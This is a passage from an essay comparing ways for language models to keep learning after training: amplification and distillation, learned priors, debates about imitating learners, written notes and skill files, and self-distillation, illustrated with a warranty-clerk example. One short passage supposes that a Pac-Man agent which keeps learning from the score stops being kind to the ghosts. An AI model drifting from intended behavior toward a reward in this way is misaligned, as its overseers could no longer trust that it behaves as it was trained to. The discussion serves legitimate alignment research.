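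Christiano answers that no single person has to hold all the knowledge. One copy might be responsible for the claim that reality satisfies condition A and another for the claim that it satisfies condition B, and they could pass the combined theory around without either understanding all of it. He asks what people can do with knowledge in one head that a group could not do with the same knowledge spread among its members. Discussing calculus, he argues that anything people can write down formally is easy to distribute. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach a conclusion that would take much longer to reach by formal steps, and Christiano thinks amplification suits exactly such cases.

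This explains how a tree could use calculus after somebody has formalized it, but it explains less well how the tree would invent it. Reading time is much less of a worry than it was in 2018, because a model can now take in the equivalent of several books in one call. The difficulty Patel's saxophone students faced remains, since they could read everything their predecessors had left and still be unable to play.

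Another critic framed the problem in terms of state, which is everything a worker has to keep in mind to continue. Some problems have a small state. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, keeps all its progress in one table, so a worker can hand over the table and leave. The critic suspects that creative science and engineering have a large state, which includes where the scientist is now, what she has already tried, and what she thought of each attempt. A replacement might spend a week learning all this and then leave before she could add to it. Findings in one branch of the work may also change what is worth trying in another, but workers arranged in a tree can pass messages only up and down.

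Christiano replies that a tree can spread a wide state over many calls, though he admits nobody yet knows whether this works. If one branch needs what another has found, it can rerun that entire branch as a subquestion. This would be enormously wasteful, but he doesn't mind, because distillation is supposed to spare developers from running the full tree.

The warranty company shows how the reply works and how much computation it needs. Suppose that 10,000 claims arrive in a year and nobody knows which of them belong together. An unlimited tree could find the three appeals from the same supplier by comparing every claim with every other, which takes about 50 million comparisons. A clerk finds them by remembering two earlier cases. For a developer, the extra computation is harmless only if the next model can learn to reach the result directly. Evans and colleagues argued that no one can, in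 general, compress an exponentially large tree into a single call, so Christiano's reply is more convincing for HCH than for a model that somebody has to train. The critics offered plausible examples of wide state but did not prove that a group could not share it. Their objection is therefore unresolved, though experiments could settle it.

### Data through a readable document

Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020) offers a possible answer to Wei Dai's question of why one shouldn't just train an ordinary model on the data. Christiano writes that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses a "wrong" prior. A prior is what a learner expects before seeing any data, and the Alignment Newsletter explains that every machine-learning algorithm has something that works like one. Because of its prior, a neural network needs more data than it otherwise would and generalizes in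 ways that people would not endorse. For example, all three customers who won their appeals might have photographed their receipts on a dark table. A network trained on few cases might take the table into account, though a person would ignore it.

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposes to put what the data teach into a document that people can read and judge. Call the document z. A computer searches for the z with the highest score, where

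score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the document before she sees the data. The other term adds up, over all the cases, how strongly she would have expected outcome yᵢ in case xᵢ if she believed the document. Since no one could judge millions of candidate documents, models learn to imitate her judgments. She then uses the best document to answer new questions, and a developer trains a model to give the answers she would give.

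Beth Barnes described a simplified version and called it imitative generalization. The model handles new cases by imitating a person who has read the document, instead of extending patterns it found in the data on its own. According to BlueDot Impact, which published an audio version of Barnes's post, the method might avoid some safety problems of simpler approaches, and its training objective corresponds to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

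The misprint shows how the score works. Suppose someone compares returned valves marked 4781 with the drawing, in the order in which they arrive, and the first three are all really 4718. One candidate document attributes wrong labels to separate slips, each affecting one valve in a thousand. A person finds this very plausible beforehand, so its P(z) is close to 1. The other states that this supplier's template swaps the last two digits. She gives that one chance in 10,000, but if it is true, 75% of such valves should be mislabeled. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms:

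| Mislabeled valves so far | Separate slips | Swapped digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000075 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000056 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000042 |

After one valve, separate slips are the better explanation by a factor of 13, and the clerk likewise blamed the warehouse at first. After two, swapped digits are the better explanation by a factor of 56. A manager can also check the winning document by telephoning the supplier, but she could not check a change in a network's weights that way.

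The proposal gives the overseer a purpose when data come in, because her judgment decides which explanations count as plausible. But a document that covers everything a large network learns would be far too long for one person to read. Christiano would have her use amplification to work with it, which again raises the question of what is lost when a task is split. And a clerk who can't explain why a valve looks wrong can't write it into the document either. She could include a hundred labeled photographs, but then each reader would have to learn the skill from them, much as she learned it from the valves. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not as a complete plan for making AI safe.

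The document also depends on which cases someone collects. If the company supplied its 37 refusals and three payments instead of the three valves that someone had compared with the drawing, the search might well settle on an explanation that was sensible and readable but wrong, for example that valves marked 4781 are out of warranty and the company sometimes pays anyway to keep a customer happy.

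## Copying a skill and copying the ability to learn

Suppose the pump company collects the right cases, and its next model learns to compare valves marked 4781 with the drawing. Then another supplier starts swapping the day and month in its manufacture dates, so a valve made on 3 November seems to date from 11 March, and the desk refuses claims that are still under warranty. Training gave the model what the clerk had found out about the first misprint, but not necessarily the ability to find out about the next problem. A snapshot, meaning a copy of someone's skill at one moment, can be excellent and still lack the ability to keep improving.

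### One step of imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the problem in response to a plan by the researchers Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski. In their plan, a careful person takes advice from a slightly smarter system, under rules meant to protect her from bad advice. Developers record what the two do together and train a successor to imitate it. The successor then takes the person's place and gets a slightly smarter advisor. Wyeth considers iterated amplification unstable and wants to make the amplification step safer, but he keeps the distillation step.

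Byrnes objected to that step because he thinks imitation can capture what a person knows at a given moment, but not how she works things out over weeks and months. Replacing her with a copy in the first round would therefore be "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities".

Byrnes developed the argument in a March 2026 essay, using a man called Joe as his example. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

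### From 2500 to 3500

To make his disagreement with Wyeth precise, Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess and Go by playing against itself. Developers train AlphaZero on chess until its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, reaches 2500, which is grandmaster level. They save versions from every stage of its progress and use them however they like to train an ordinary neural network, M. Then they freeze M's weights. M must then keep improving without further training or games against itself, and it passes if it reaches 3500.

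In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. For a lead of 1,000 points this is 0.997. M would have to take about 997 points out of 1,000 games against the strongest version in its training data.

Byrnes is confident that M would fail. He agrees that M could learn to play at 2500, because distilling a finished version of AlphaZero is easy. But AlphaZero improves from 2500 to 3500 by changing its network's 30 million weights over millions of games. M would have to make the same improvement with fixed weights, using only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it runs.

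Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could copy the ability to learn. A learner that could search every possible computer program for the one that best explained the records would find AlphaZero's own learning program and keep running it. No real computer can search that widely. Training a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, finds only the weights that make that transformer best fit the records. Byrnes thinks it unrealistic to expect those weights to contain a second, different learning program that can run for millions of steps. He concludes that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of training steps will do is to run them, and a developer who does that is no longer using imitation.

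A commenter on the essay gave a more exact reason: one pass through a transformer can perform only about as many successive learning steps as the model has layers, however long the context is. Each step needs the result of the one before, and the number of layers is fixed. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but Byrnes uses a thought experiment about linear algebra to argue that notes cannot replace changes to the weights.

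This argument is about what is practical, and such arguments have failed before. Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago one could have said the same about a programming task that takes an expert eight hours, since she has to learn her way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a model doesn't need to learn anything new for such a task. It has read perhaps two billion lines of code, which would take a person 100 years of reading day and night, so it can recombine what it already knows. He may be right, but this reply lets him reclassify almost any success as recombination. The chess test is more useful because the rating would settle the matter.

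### Training on records of learning

Researchers have tried smaller versions of the test. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced "algorithm distillation", in which a network trains on records of another program's learning and is then supposed to improve at new tasks while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes suspects that the networks in such experiments mostly learn good moves from the records. For example, a player might need an hour and 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game because she has to discover its weak point. Someone who has watched her may win in five minutes, but this isn't evidence that he has become better at learning games, because he learned how to beat this opponent by watching her.

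One commenter offered a counterexample, an experiment in which a student improved much faster than its teacher over the 31 rounds shown in a chart. Byrnes guessed that the teacher had gone on training long after the chart ended, and that the student had learned from those later rounds too. The commenter looked again and agreed this was likely. The chart therefore could not show whether the student had become better than anything in its training data. To test this, Byrnes suggested cutting off the records well before the teacher stops improving and checking whether the student improves beyond that point.

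Another commenter reported a small success in training a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The example runs lasted 50 steps, and the network continued to learn until step 100. This was an informal experiment on a very easy case, since the method has to track little more than how often it has tried each machine and what it has won. Still, if the result holds up, a network with fixed weights can run a simple learning rule past the point where its examples ended. How large a learning process such a network can hold remains in dispute, and AlphaZero's involves changes to millions of weights.

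### A faithful enough imitation

Wyeth's main reply is that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. If a copy of the warranty clerk cannot catch a second misprint, it is a poor copy, perhaps because its training data were too limited. He sees this as a weakness in current methods of imitation, which better methods could overcome.

Wyeth called the claim that M would reach 3500 "certainly false" when he thought it was about current methods. After Byrnes explained that it also covered future methods, Wyeth said those would succeed. He added that the imitator should have access to the same chess simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero, but would not have to use AlphaZero's search. Byrnes's test allowed M no further games, so Wyeth's second answer applies to a much easier test.

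Wyeth has in mind an imitator that keeps changing while it is in use. It might update its weights, using a procedure it learned by imitating a learner, or its activations might be rich enough to achieve the same thing. He thinks text in the context window is probably not enough, though a vast amount of written reasoning might be.

Byrnes restated the idea in a form they could both accept. Developers write down a whole family of learning algorithms, and imitation finds the member that behaves most like the teacher. He agreed that this could work in principle, but developers would first have to write a family that includes the way people learn. Byrnes thinks that requires working out how the brain learns.

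He also asked why anyone with such a method would need the rest of Wyeth's plan when they could imitate one capable person and run a million copies at 100 times her speed. Wyeth answered that nobody has ever lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do after that long. He added that running many copies for shorter periods would probably be less powerful than easier ways of building AI, and that he eventually wants systems that exceed human ability.

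### Changing the weights

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected to a different part of the argument, Byrnes's claim that a program that learns like AlphaZero needs a tree search in its code. Gwern thinks a language model could carry out the search in text. A Go board has 361 points, so the model can write out a position, with an estimate of how good each move is, in a few hundred tokens. A context of 200,000 tokens has room for about 200 such positions, enough for 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model uses the resulting positions to correct its first estimates, for example by raising the fourth move's value by 0.01. Training then adjusts its weights so that it gives the corrected estimates straight away. The model moves on to a later position, plays the game to the end and starts another.

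Gwern expects this to be much less efficient than AlphaZero, and the model would still need some way to apply the rules of Go. Byrnes did not particularly disagree with the proposal. His point had been that something must update the weights as the system runs, and Gwern's procedure includes such updates.

Periodic fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, would be simpler still. Wyeth had long argued that learning inside the context would not be enough, but he says this view has made his predictions worse. He now weakly prefers to bet that somewhat cleverer fine-tuning, or distillation of a model's own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. One commenter imagined a model learning about a job for several months in a context of ten million tokens, after which developers add its successful results to the next model's training. Another suggested that successive versions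 of ChatGPT already learn from experience this way, if the developers count as part of the system.

Byrnes accepts that repeated self-distillation meets his own definition of a continual learning algorithm, because a program keeps changing the weights. He doubts that language models sealed off from the world could use it to develop useful new concepts. How well fine-tuning works in practice is an empirical question.

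The three of them agree more than they seem to. Wyeth agrees that a frozen model of the current kind would fail the chess test, and each of the remedies includes a procedure that changes the weights, although Wyeth leaves some room for rich activations. The model may produce the material for each change, as Gwern proposes, but training code outside the model has to make the change. The three disagree about how hard it will be to find a good procedure and whether the result still counts as imitation. A few commenters reject the need to change the weights and expect that a model with fixed weights could learn enough by reasoning at length in writing.

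The distinction matters for safety because Wyeth's plan assumes that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes imagines a program that learns Pac-Man from players who were all kind to the ghosts. If developers then let it keep learning from the score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth answers that his system would learn only as the person it imitates would learn, without a separate goal such as a score. This protects the plan only if someone finds the method of imitation it needs.

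The step backwards in the chess example is recoverable because the learning process is available. Anyone who has AlphaZero's code can put a distilled network rated 2500 back into self-play, and it will probably go on improving. Nobody has equivalent code for the warranty clerk. Records of her decisions contain the results of her learning but not the process, so a developer who has only those records has to supply some other way of learning.

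### Routines that revise routines

Organization theorists make a similar distinction between doing a job and changing how people do it. Zollo and Winter distinguish operational routines from learning or search routines in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, an early version of their 2002 article *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*. People follow an operational routine when they use known procedures to fill and ship a customer's order. If the firm decides to upgrade its production, they use a learning or search routine to find out what to change in other routines.

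On one definition, a firm has a dynamic capability when it has learned to revise its operational routines systematically. One example is a firm that uses much the same development process to bring out one innovative product after another. A firm that responds inventively to each crisis but follows no such pattern does not have one.

The computer company Hewlett-Packard built this kind of capability for managing alliances with other firms. It created a database of its past alliances, asked for a written analysis of what had gone right and wrong in each, and collected the lessons in a binder that grew to 400 pages. A team of experts kept the binder up to date and taught its contents to other managers. The glassmaker Corning deliberately wrote nothing down and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Both approaches seem to have succeeded, but Corning's was more vulnerable to people leaving.

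Another firm that obtained the binder would have a snapshot of what Hewlett-Packard knew about alliances, but not the people who revise it or what they learned by writing it. Zollo and Winter argue that writing a manual forces people to decide what works and why, and that this can be worth as much as the manual. They expect the benefit to be greatest for rare and varied tasks, where people have few chances to learn from repetition. In a study of American bank mergers, buyers that put more effort into writing down how to integrate an acquired bank did better, but those that had made more acquisitions did not do significantly better. A study of about 1,000 hospitals found a similar pattern in efforts to cut costs. The evidence is preliminary, and the pattern may arise simply because well-run organizations write more down.

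Learning routines also cost money. Zollo and Winter say that when conditions hardly change, a single episode of learning may give a firm routines that work for a long time. If the pump company had one supplier with one permanent fault, a single distillation would be enough. When conditions change quickly, the firm needs systematic learning, and when the direction of change is unpredictable, it also has to keep revising its learning routines.

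Salvato (2021) contrasts this picture, in which high-level routines act on other routines, with the view that all routines are inherently dynamic. The second view fits Feldman's study of student housing and the warranty clerk's change to the desk's practice. The two levels are easier to separate in a language model, because answering claims never changes its weights.

### Whether the training loop can do this

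Iterated amplification contains something that looks like a learning routine. The model answers questions, and the loop around it systematically changes how the model answers them. Byrnes's argument applies to a model that developers take out of the loop and deploy. It does not rule out learning by the loop, because each round updates the weights.

It also applies to one part of the loop, H′, the model that imitates the overseer. A human overseer would learn from month to month, but H′ has fixed weights until somebody retrains it. Her answers to occasional new questions would also pass on to H′ whatever she had learned in the meantime. If developers stopped consulting her, they would take the step Byrnes warned against. This could not matter in the 2018 experiments, because the overseer was a short program that never learned anything.

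Zollo and Winter describe organizational learning as a cycle of four steps: people think of new ways to do a task, the firm chooses among them, it spreads the chosen one to other places, and practice makes it habitual. Distillation does the last two steps very well, since every later call uses the same weights. The first two are harder. In Zollo and Winter's account, the outside world both prompts new ideas and shows whether the firm's current behavior works. The 2018 loop gets neither new prompts nor feedback from outside unless a developer feeds in what happened after the model's answers.

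At the pump company, a loop in this role might run once a month. A clerk inspects a random sample of returned parts, including some whose owners accepted a refusal. One call compares the month's errors and suggests a new subquestion for the overseer, such as whether the date on the label fits the supplier's delivery records. The company tests the subquestion on claims with known correct outcomes, keeps it if it reduces mistakes, and trains the next model. Such a loop could catch both the swapped digits and the swapped dates because it is not specific to any one fault.

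How often the loop runs also matters. If the second misprint causes as many wrong refusals as the first, about 7.5 a month, a monthly loop that detects the fault in its first sample will let 7 or 8 through, while one that runs every six months will let through about 45.

This procedure would miss some faults. If a new valve tends to fail in the month after the warranty ends, every refusal is correct under the terms, and the company may learn of the problem only when its customers leave. Someone then has to change what the loop checks for. A training loop can therefore move the problem of learning up a level without solving it, which is Zollo and Winter's criticism of an earlier definition of dynamic capabilities.

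Developers could train a model to do part of this work, using records of past revisions that show which comparisons uncovered a fault and which changes helped. By Byrnes's argument, the model would acquire a snapshot of someone's skill at revising. That snapshot is still useful inside a running loop, since AlphaZero's network is also a snapshot after every update, and the program around it does the updating. If the pump company sold its finished model to a competitor, the competitor would get the corrections for both misprints. To catch a third misprint, the competitor would need its own inspections and its own way to train the model on the results.

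## Written notes as an alternative store

The competitor that buys the pump company's model could also ask for the company's files. If someone had written down how the clerks found both misprints, any model could read the account at the start of a call, without further training. Comparing a valve with a drawing is much easier to describe than playing the saxophone, which Patel's students never learned to do even though they had notes. A model can therefore gain some know-how by reading, even in a stateless call, and developers have built a lot of software to supply the right text.

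### How a note reaches a call

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It runs inside a program called a harness, which carries out its actions and controls what goes into its context. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how four harnesses handle notes.

The simplest kind of note is a memory file, which the harness copies into the context at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while Codex and OpenCode read AGENTS.md. People can write project instructions in these files, and Claude Code also keeps notes that the model writes for itself. The pump company could add a line about the supplier's labels, but that line would take up context in every call, including calls that don't involve the labels.

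A skill file takes up less of the model's context. It sits in a folder, sometimes with scripts and reference material, and begins with a name and a short description. The harness first shows the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills, and loads a skill's full instructions if the model picks it. That choice depends largely on the description. If the company describes its skill as "what to do when a customer disputes a part number", nothing in the description would lead the model to open it for a customer who hasn't complained.

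Software can also search the records for the earlier claims most similar to a new one and copy them into the context, so nobody has to draw a lesson from them in advance. But the model then learns from whatever the search returns. Of the 40 valves marked 4781 in the earlier example, the company refused 37 for good and paid for three after an appeal. If the software picks five of these claims at random, all five will be refusals about two times in three. Someone would first have to realize that the search needs to favor appeals.

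### When notes pile up or go out of date

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in the context, plus detailed documentation to look up later. Its author thinks current models are still poor at this because it is hard to work out what a fresh copy would not know and to guess how that copy will read the note. Models can also give notes too much weight. In the author's experience, Kimi K2.5 brings up notes even when they are irrelevant to the question.

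The essay estimates how quickly memories would fill the context. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it will run out of room after 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the room will last more than a year. The author expects a better model to have arrived by then, which would inherit the notes and shorten them.

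The notes are in ordinary language, so the pump company could keep them if it switched to another developer's model, which is an important advantage over weights.

Skill files also accumulate, although the model at first reads only their descriptions. If each description takes 50 tokens, the descriptions of 34,000 skills take 1.7 million tokens. The model then has to search for skills as well as choose among them, and it can miss the right one.

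A note can also become false. If the supplier repairs its template in the ninth month, a model following the note "treat 4781 from this supplier as 4718" will start paying for old valves whose warranty ran out years ago. A note to compare the valve with the drawing would stay correct and waste only a little time. Nelson and Winter thought the cost of keeping manuals up to date was one reason firms rely on practice. A model can write a manual cheaply, but someone still has to find out whether the supplier has changed its labels.

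### Agents with and without notes

*SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without suitable skill files. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, the files raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. Concise instructions worked better than exhaustive documentation. Dong and colleagues note that scores fell on 13 tasks. They also regard the average gain as an upper bound, because a person who knew each task had already picked the relevant files.

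Models were worse at writing such files for themselves. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark the models' own files lowered the average score by 1.3 points. Even files chosen by people lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. The largest drop came on a task the model already did well, where the file contradicted what it would have done otherwise. The benchmark's tasks have since changed (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026), so figures from different versions are only roughly comparable.

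These results show that a good manual helps, but a clerk also learns from her own earlier cases. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an experiment closer to her situation, in which an agent worked through several examples of the same kind of task. The agent always had skill files written by people. In one condition it also kept its observations from earlier examples, and in the other it did not. After the first attempt, a program checked the work, and the agent tried again with the program's feedback.

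| Share of runs that succeeded | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 48% | 64% |
| Second attempt, after feedback | 60% | 74% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. Memory of earlier examples raised the first-attempt rate by 16 points, slightly more than the 12 points that an agent without memory gained from feedback on its own attempt. This is good evidence that notes can carry experience from one call to the next. However, the researchers were testing their own system. It also kept a separate memory for each kind of task, so the agent never had to pick the right note from a large collection.

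*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested whether such experience also helps with new tasks. The researchers let one agent explore a simulated world, then gave new agents none, some or all of its memory. The more memory the new agents received, the more often they solved new tasks and the fewer steps they took.

Gains were smaller on long programming tasks in *EngramBench* (2026). With a full set of skills, the agents' programs passed 51.25% of checks, up from 46.63%, with 12 runs in each condition. Most of the improvement came from one task, where the share rose from 18.52% to 33.33%, while on another it fell slightly. With four tasks and so few runs, the small changes could easily be due to chance. The skills described how to structure a program but deliberately left out exact syntax, so the agents could still get the details wrong.

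*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that memory files describing a software project did not significantly improve coding agents' performance, even though the agents followed the instructions and tested and explored more thoroughly as a result. The files may have added little because an agent can learn much of what they contain by reading the project's code. A note about misprinted labels would be more useful, because the model cannot discover the misprint from the claim.

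A useful note helps only if the model opens it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents in three settings where the right skill files were always available. Agents were told to load the files, had to decide for themselves whether to load them, or had to pick them out from among irrelevant files. Performance dropped substantially across these settings. The pump company should therefore expect less from its notes than a test with one well-chosen file would suggest.

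### Editing notes against changing weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) directly compares written notes with changes to a model's weights. The researchers tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion weights. Two methods leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and drops entries in a playbook. Four other methods train the weights, and two compress context into a form the network can use.

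In one test, the model had to learn to use software tools, then answer finance questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA quickly improved the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, a self-distillation method that trains the model while pulling it toward its own previous outputs, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

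GEPA lost its skill at finance because it carried a single set of instructions from subject to subject and kept rewriting it, so this result does not show that written notes in general fail to preserve earlier skills. A company could save the finance instructions in a separate file and retrieve them word for word. It would then have to ensure that the model opens the right file, which the experiments on skills suggest is hard.

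A second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia from one month to the next. GEPA scored highest of any method on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15. The paper first presents this as a conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones, but its appendix weakens that reading, because many of the edits had only changed formatting or the order of a list. When the researchers removed these edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost old facts, though it did not learn the new ones either. The two reinforcement-learning methods reached about 0.22 on the last month's changes, up from 0.17 before training. None of the eight methods looked up the current article, which would be the most obvious way to use written records for facts that change.

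The researchers also asked the model to read companies' annual reports and predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained it on the reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years, while SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one later year was left to test. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that SDFT had learned something lasting about markets.

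The last test is closest to office work. An agent carried out chains of steps in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying the renamed label to a particular email. With an ACE playbook, a larger model of about 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4% without one. The small model could not complete any three-step chains until the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts, after which it completed 40%. The test cannot show which store is better, because the two methods used different models and the small one learned from a better teacher. Both methods improved on the untrained model at every length, but both rarely succeeded at ten steps.

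The paper concludes that notes alone are not enough in most of these settings. That may be too broad, since the success of written instructions depends heavily on how well the model reads them, and the researchers mostly used a small model that was not allowed to reason at length. Their finding that different kinds of change call for different methods is better supported. A note can easily correct one fact, but a weak pattern spread over thousands of reports is hard to put into words.

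### A textbook on linear algebra

Byrnes thinks notes have a limit that better writing would not remove. In the discussion of his March 2026 essay, he proposes training a model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. He predicts that the model could not build on the books' ideas or answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

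His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. To understand an eigenvector, a student has to understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and in every pass it has to interpret the textbook with the same weights. Byrnes argues that if the model can't understand a sentence about matrices on the first pass, it still won't understand it on the thousandth.

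A person with the same books would also struggle at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed, and she could read sentences that had meant nothing to her. Her scratchpad matters less than this change. If she could send it back to before she began, her earlier self would still need weeks of study.

One commenter replied that a model can work through many more successive steps in a long written argument than the layers of a single pass allow, because each token it writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first. The model might also write an explanation of matrices that suits it better than the textbook's. It keeps a cache of the temporary numbers it computed for earlier tokens, the working memory that Patel found so bulky. On later passes, it could use a representation of "matrix" in that cache much as it uses knowledge in its weights.

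Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain good explanations already, and that the model's written reasoning only adds more text of the same kind. He pointed out that the early layers of a new forward pass can use what later layers computed for previous tokens only through the words the model wrote. He accepted that a model could follow any written procedure mechanically, as a computer does, but thought this was an unrealistic way to understand a new field.

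The commenter still thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations its early layers could use, to try several explanations, and to notice when one had failed. He agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on this scale, since the necessary mathematics is already in the training data.

Byrnes's argument is plausible for a large body of unfamiliar concepts, but it does not establish how large that body has to be before notes stop working. An experiment could establish this, but Byrnes wrote that nobody had run it, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a full version.

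*Introducing talkie* describes a model trained only on text from before 1931, decades before the programming language Python existed. Given a few Python functions as examples, it solved some programming problems. In one, the example function encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder mainly by changing a plus to a minus. This shows that a model can use a new notation it has only just read, though the step is very small. The model could not take Byrnes's test, because mathematicians had already invented matrices in the nineteenth century and because its context holds only 2,048 tokens, according to the model page *talkie 1930 13b base hf*.

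*Nothing from Something* (2026) removed text that mentioned numbers from the training data, trained models on arithmetic problems without zero, and then tested them on problems with zero. The models learned the arithmetic through training, so the experiment cannot show what a model would learn from a textbook in its context.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning from context on a larger scale, with material that experts wrote to contain knowledge a model would not already have. Without this material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so its successes with the material depended almost entirely on what it had just read. Models can therefore use new rules and facts from their context, but they can interpret this new material with concepts they already have, because the tasks do not remove a whole field of basic concepts from the training data. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered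 Specification* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, twelve methods more elaborate than giving the model the full text performed little better.

### What fits in a note

Notes store know-how well when someone can state it briefly in terms the model can already interpret, and when it is clear which tasks it applies to. The check for swapped digits and the spoke pattern for pepperoni meet both conditions. Notes are also better than weights for prices, warranty terms and other facts that may soon change, provided someone keeps the notes current.

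Written notes store know-how poorly when its owner cannot explain it, or when a reader needs months of practice to understand the explanation. An experienced clerk could write "check whether the valve looks wrong", but a model would learn almost nothing from this. A hundred labeled photographs might teach it part of what she sees, but it would have to process all of them again in every call.

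## Training job experience into the weights

A developer can train a model to answer as if it had just seen the clerk's hundred photographs, so that it doesn't have to process them in every call. Researchers call this context distillation. A teacher model answers with useful material in its context, and a student model learns to give the same answers without that material.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to two earlier papers, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Amanda Askell and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong, 2022). Early versions typically used fixed material, such as a few examples or guidelines for behavior. The teacher wrote answers with this material in its context, and the student trained on the saved answers. A company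 that begins every call with the same long instructions could save money by training them into the model this way, but the model would learn nothing about what happened on the job.

Training on saved answers also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. The teacher would rarely begin a letter to a customer with the wrong part number, so the saved letters don't show how to recover from that. If the student does it, one mistake tends to lead to another. Several methods from 2026 therefore have the student write answers and the teacher correct them. Training a model on answers it has written itself is called on-policy training.

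### One model as teacher and student

SDFT, which did well in some of the comparisons with written notes, is short for self-distillation fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start with a collection of questions, each with a demonstration, meaning a good answer from an expert. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a question x and writes an answer y.
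2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, receives x, the demonstration c and a request to answer in its own way. It doesn't write an answer. At each point in the student's answer, it computes how likely it would be to continue with each possible token.
3. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.
4. The program also moves the teacher's weights a small way toward the student's, by between 1% and 5%, so that the teacher improves too but changes slowly.

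The third step lowers this loss:

L = average over the student's answers y of log [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x, c) ]

P and Q are the probabilities that the student and the teacher, respectively, assign to the student's answer. The loss is zero when the student already answers as it would with the demonstration in its context.

For example, a student might receive a claim for a valve marked 4781, with a photograph of the valve and the drawing. The demonstration shows a clerk comparing the photograph with the drawing and paying the claim. The student assigns a probability of 90% to "refuse" and 10% to "pay" at the word that decides the claim, while the teacher assigns 20% to "refuse" and 80% to "pay". This word then adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, to the loss. If training brings the student to 50% for each, the word adds about 0.22.

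In this formula, the student's probabilities determine how much each word counts. Shenfeld and colleagues prefer it in theory but report that a version weighted by the teacher's probabilities, like the loss in ordinary distillation, worked best in practice.

### How a demonstration becomes a reward

The method resembles reinforcement learning, but nobody has to write a reward. A common form of reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a high reward r without moving far from the model's current behavior π. The best new behavior is then

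π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r/β),

where β sets how strongly the training penalizes change. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that, apart from constants, r equals log π_new(y | x) − log π(y | x). Nobody knows π_new in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration in its context already behaves roughly like it, which gives

r = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x).

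So an answer gets a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more likely. In the valve example, "pay" gets about 2.1 and "refuse" about −1.5.

They tested the assumption on a task in which a model has to choose the right software tool for a request. The model succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with a demonstration, which is unsurprising because each demonstration contained the right choice. They also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them, which is better evidence. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained to copy the demonstrations did (0.68 against 1.26 on the distance measure used in the loss).

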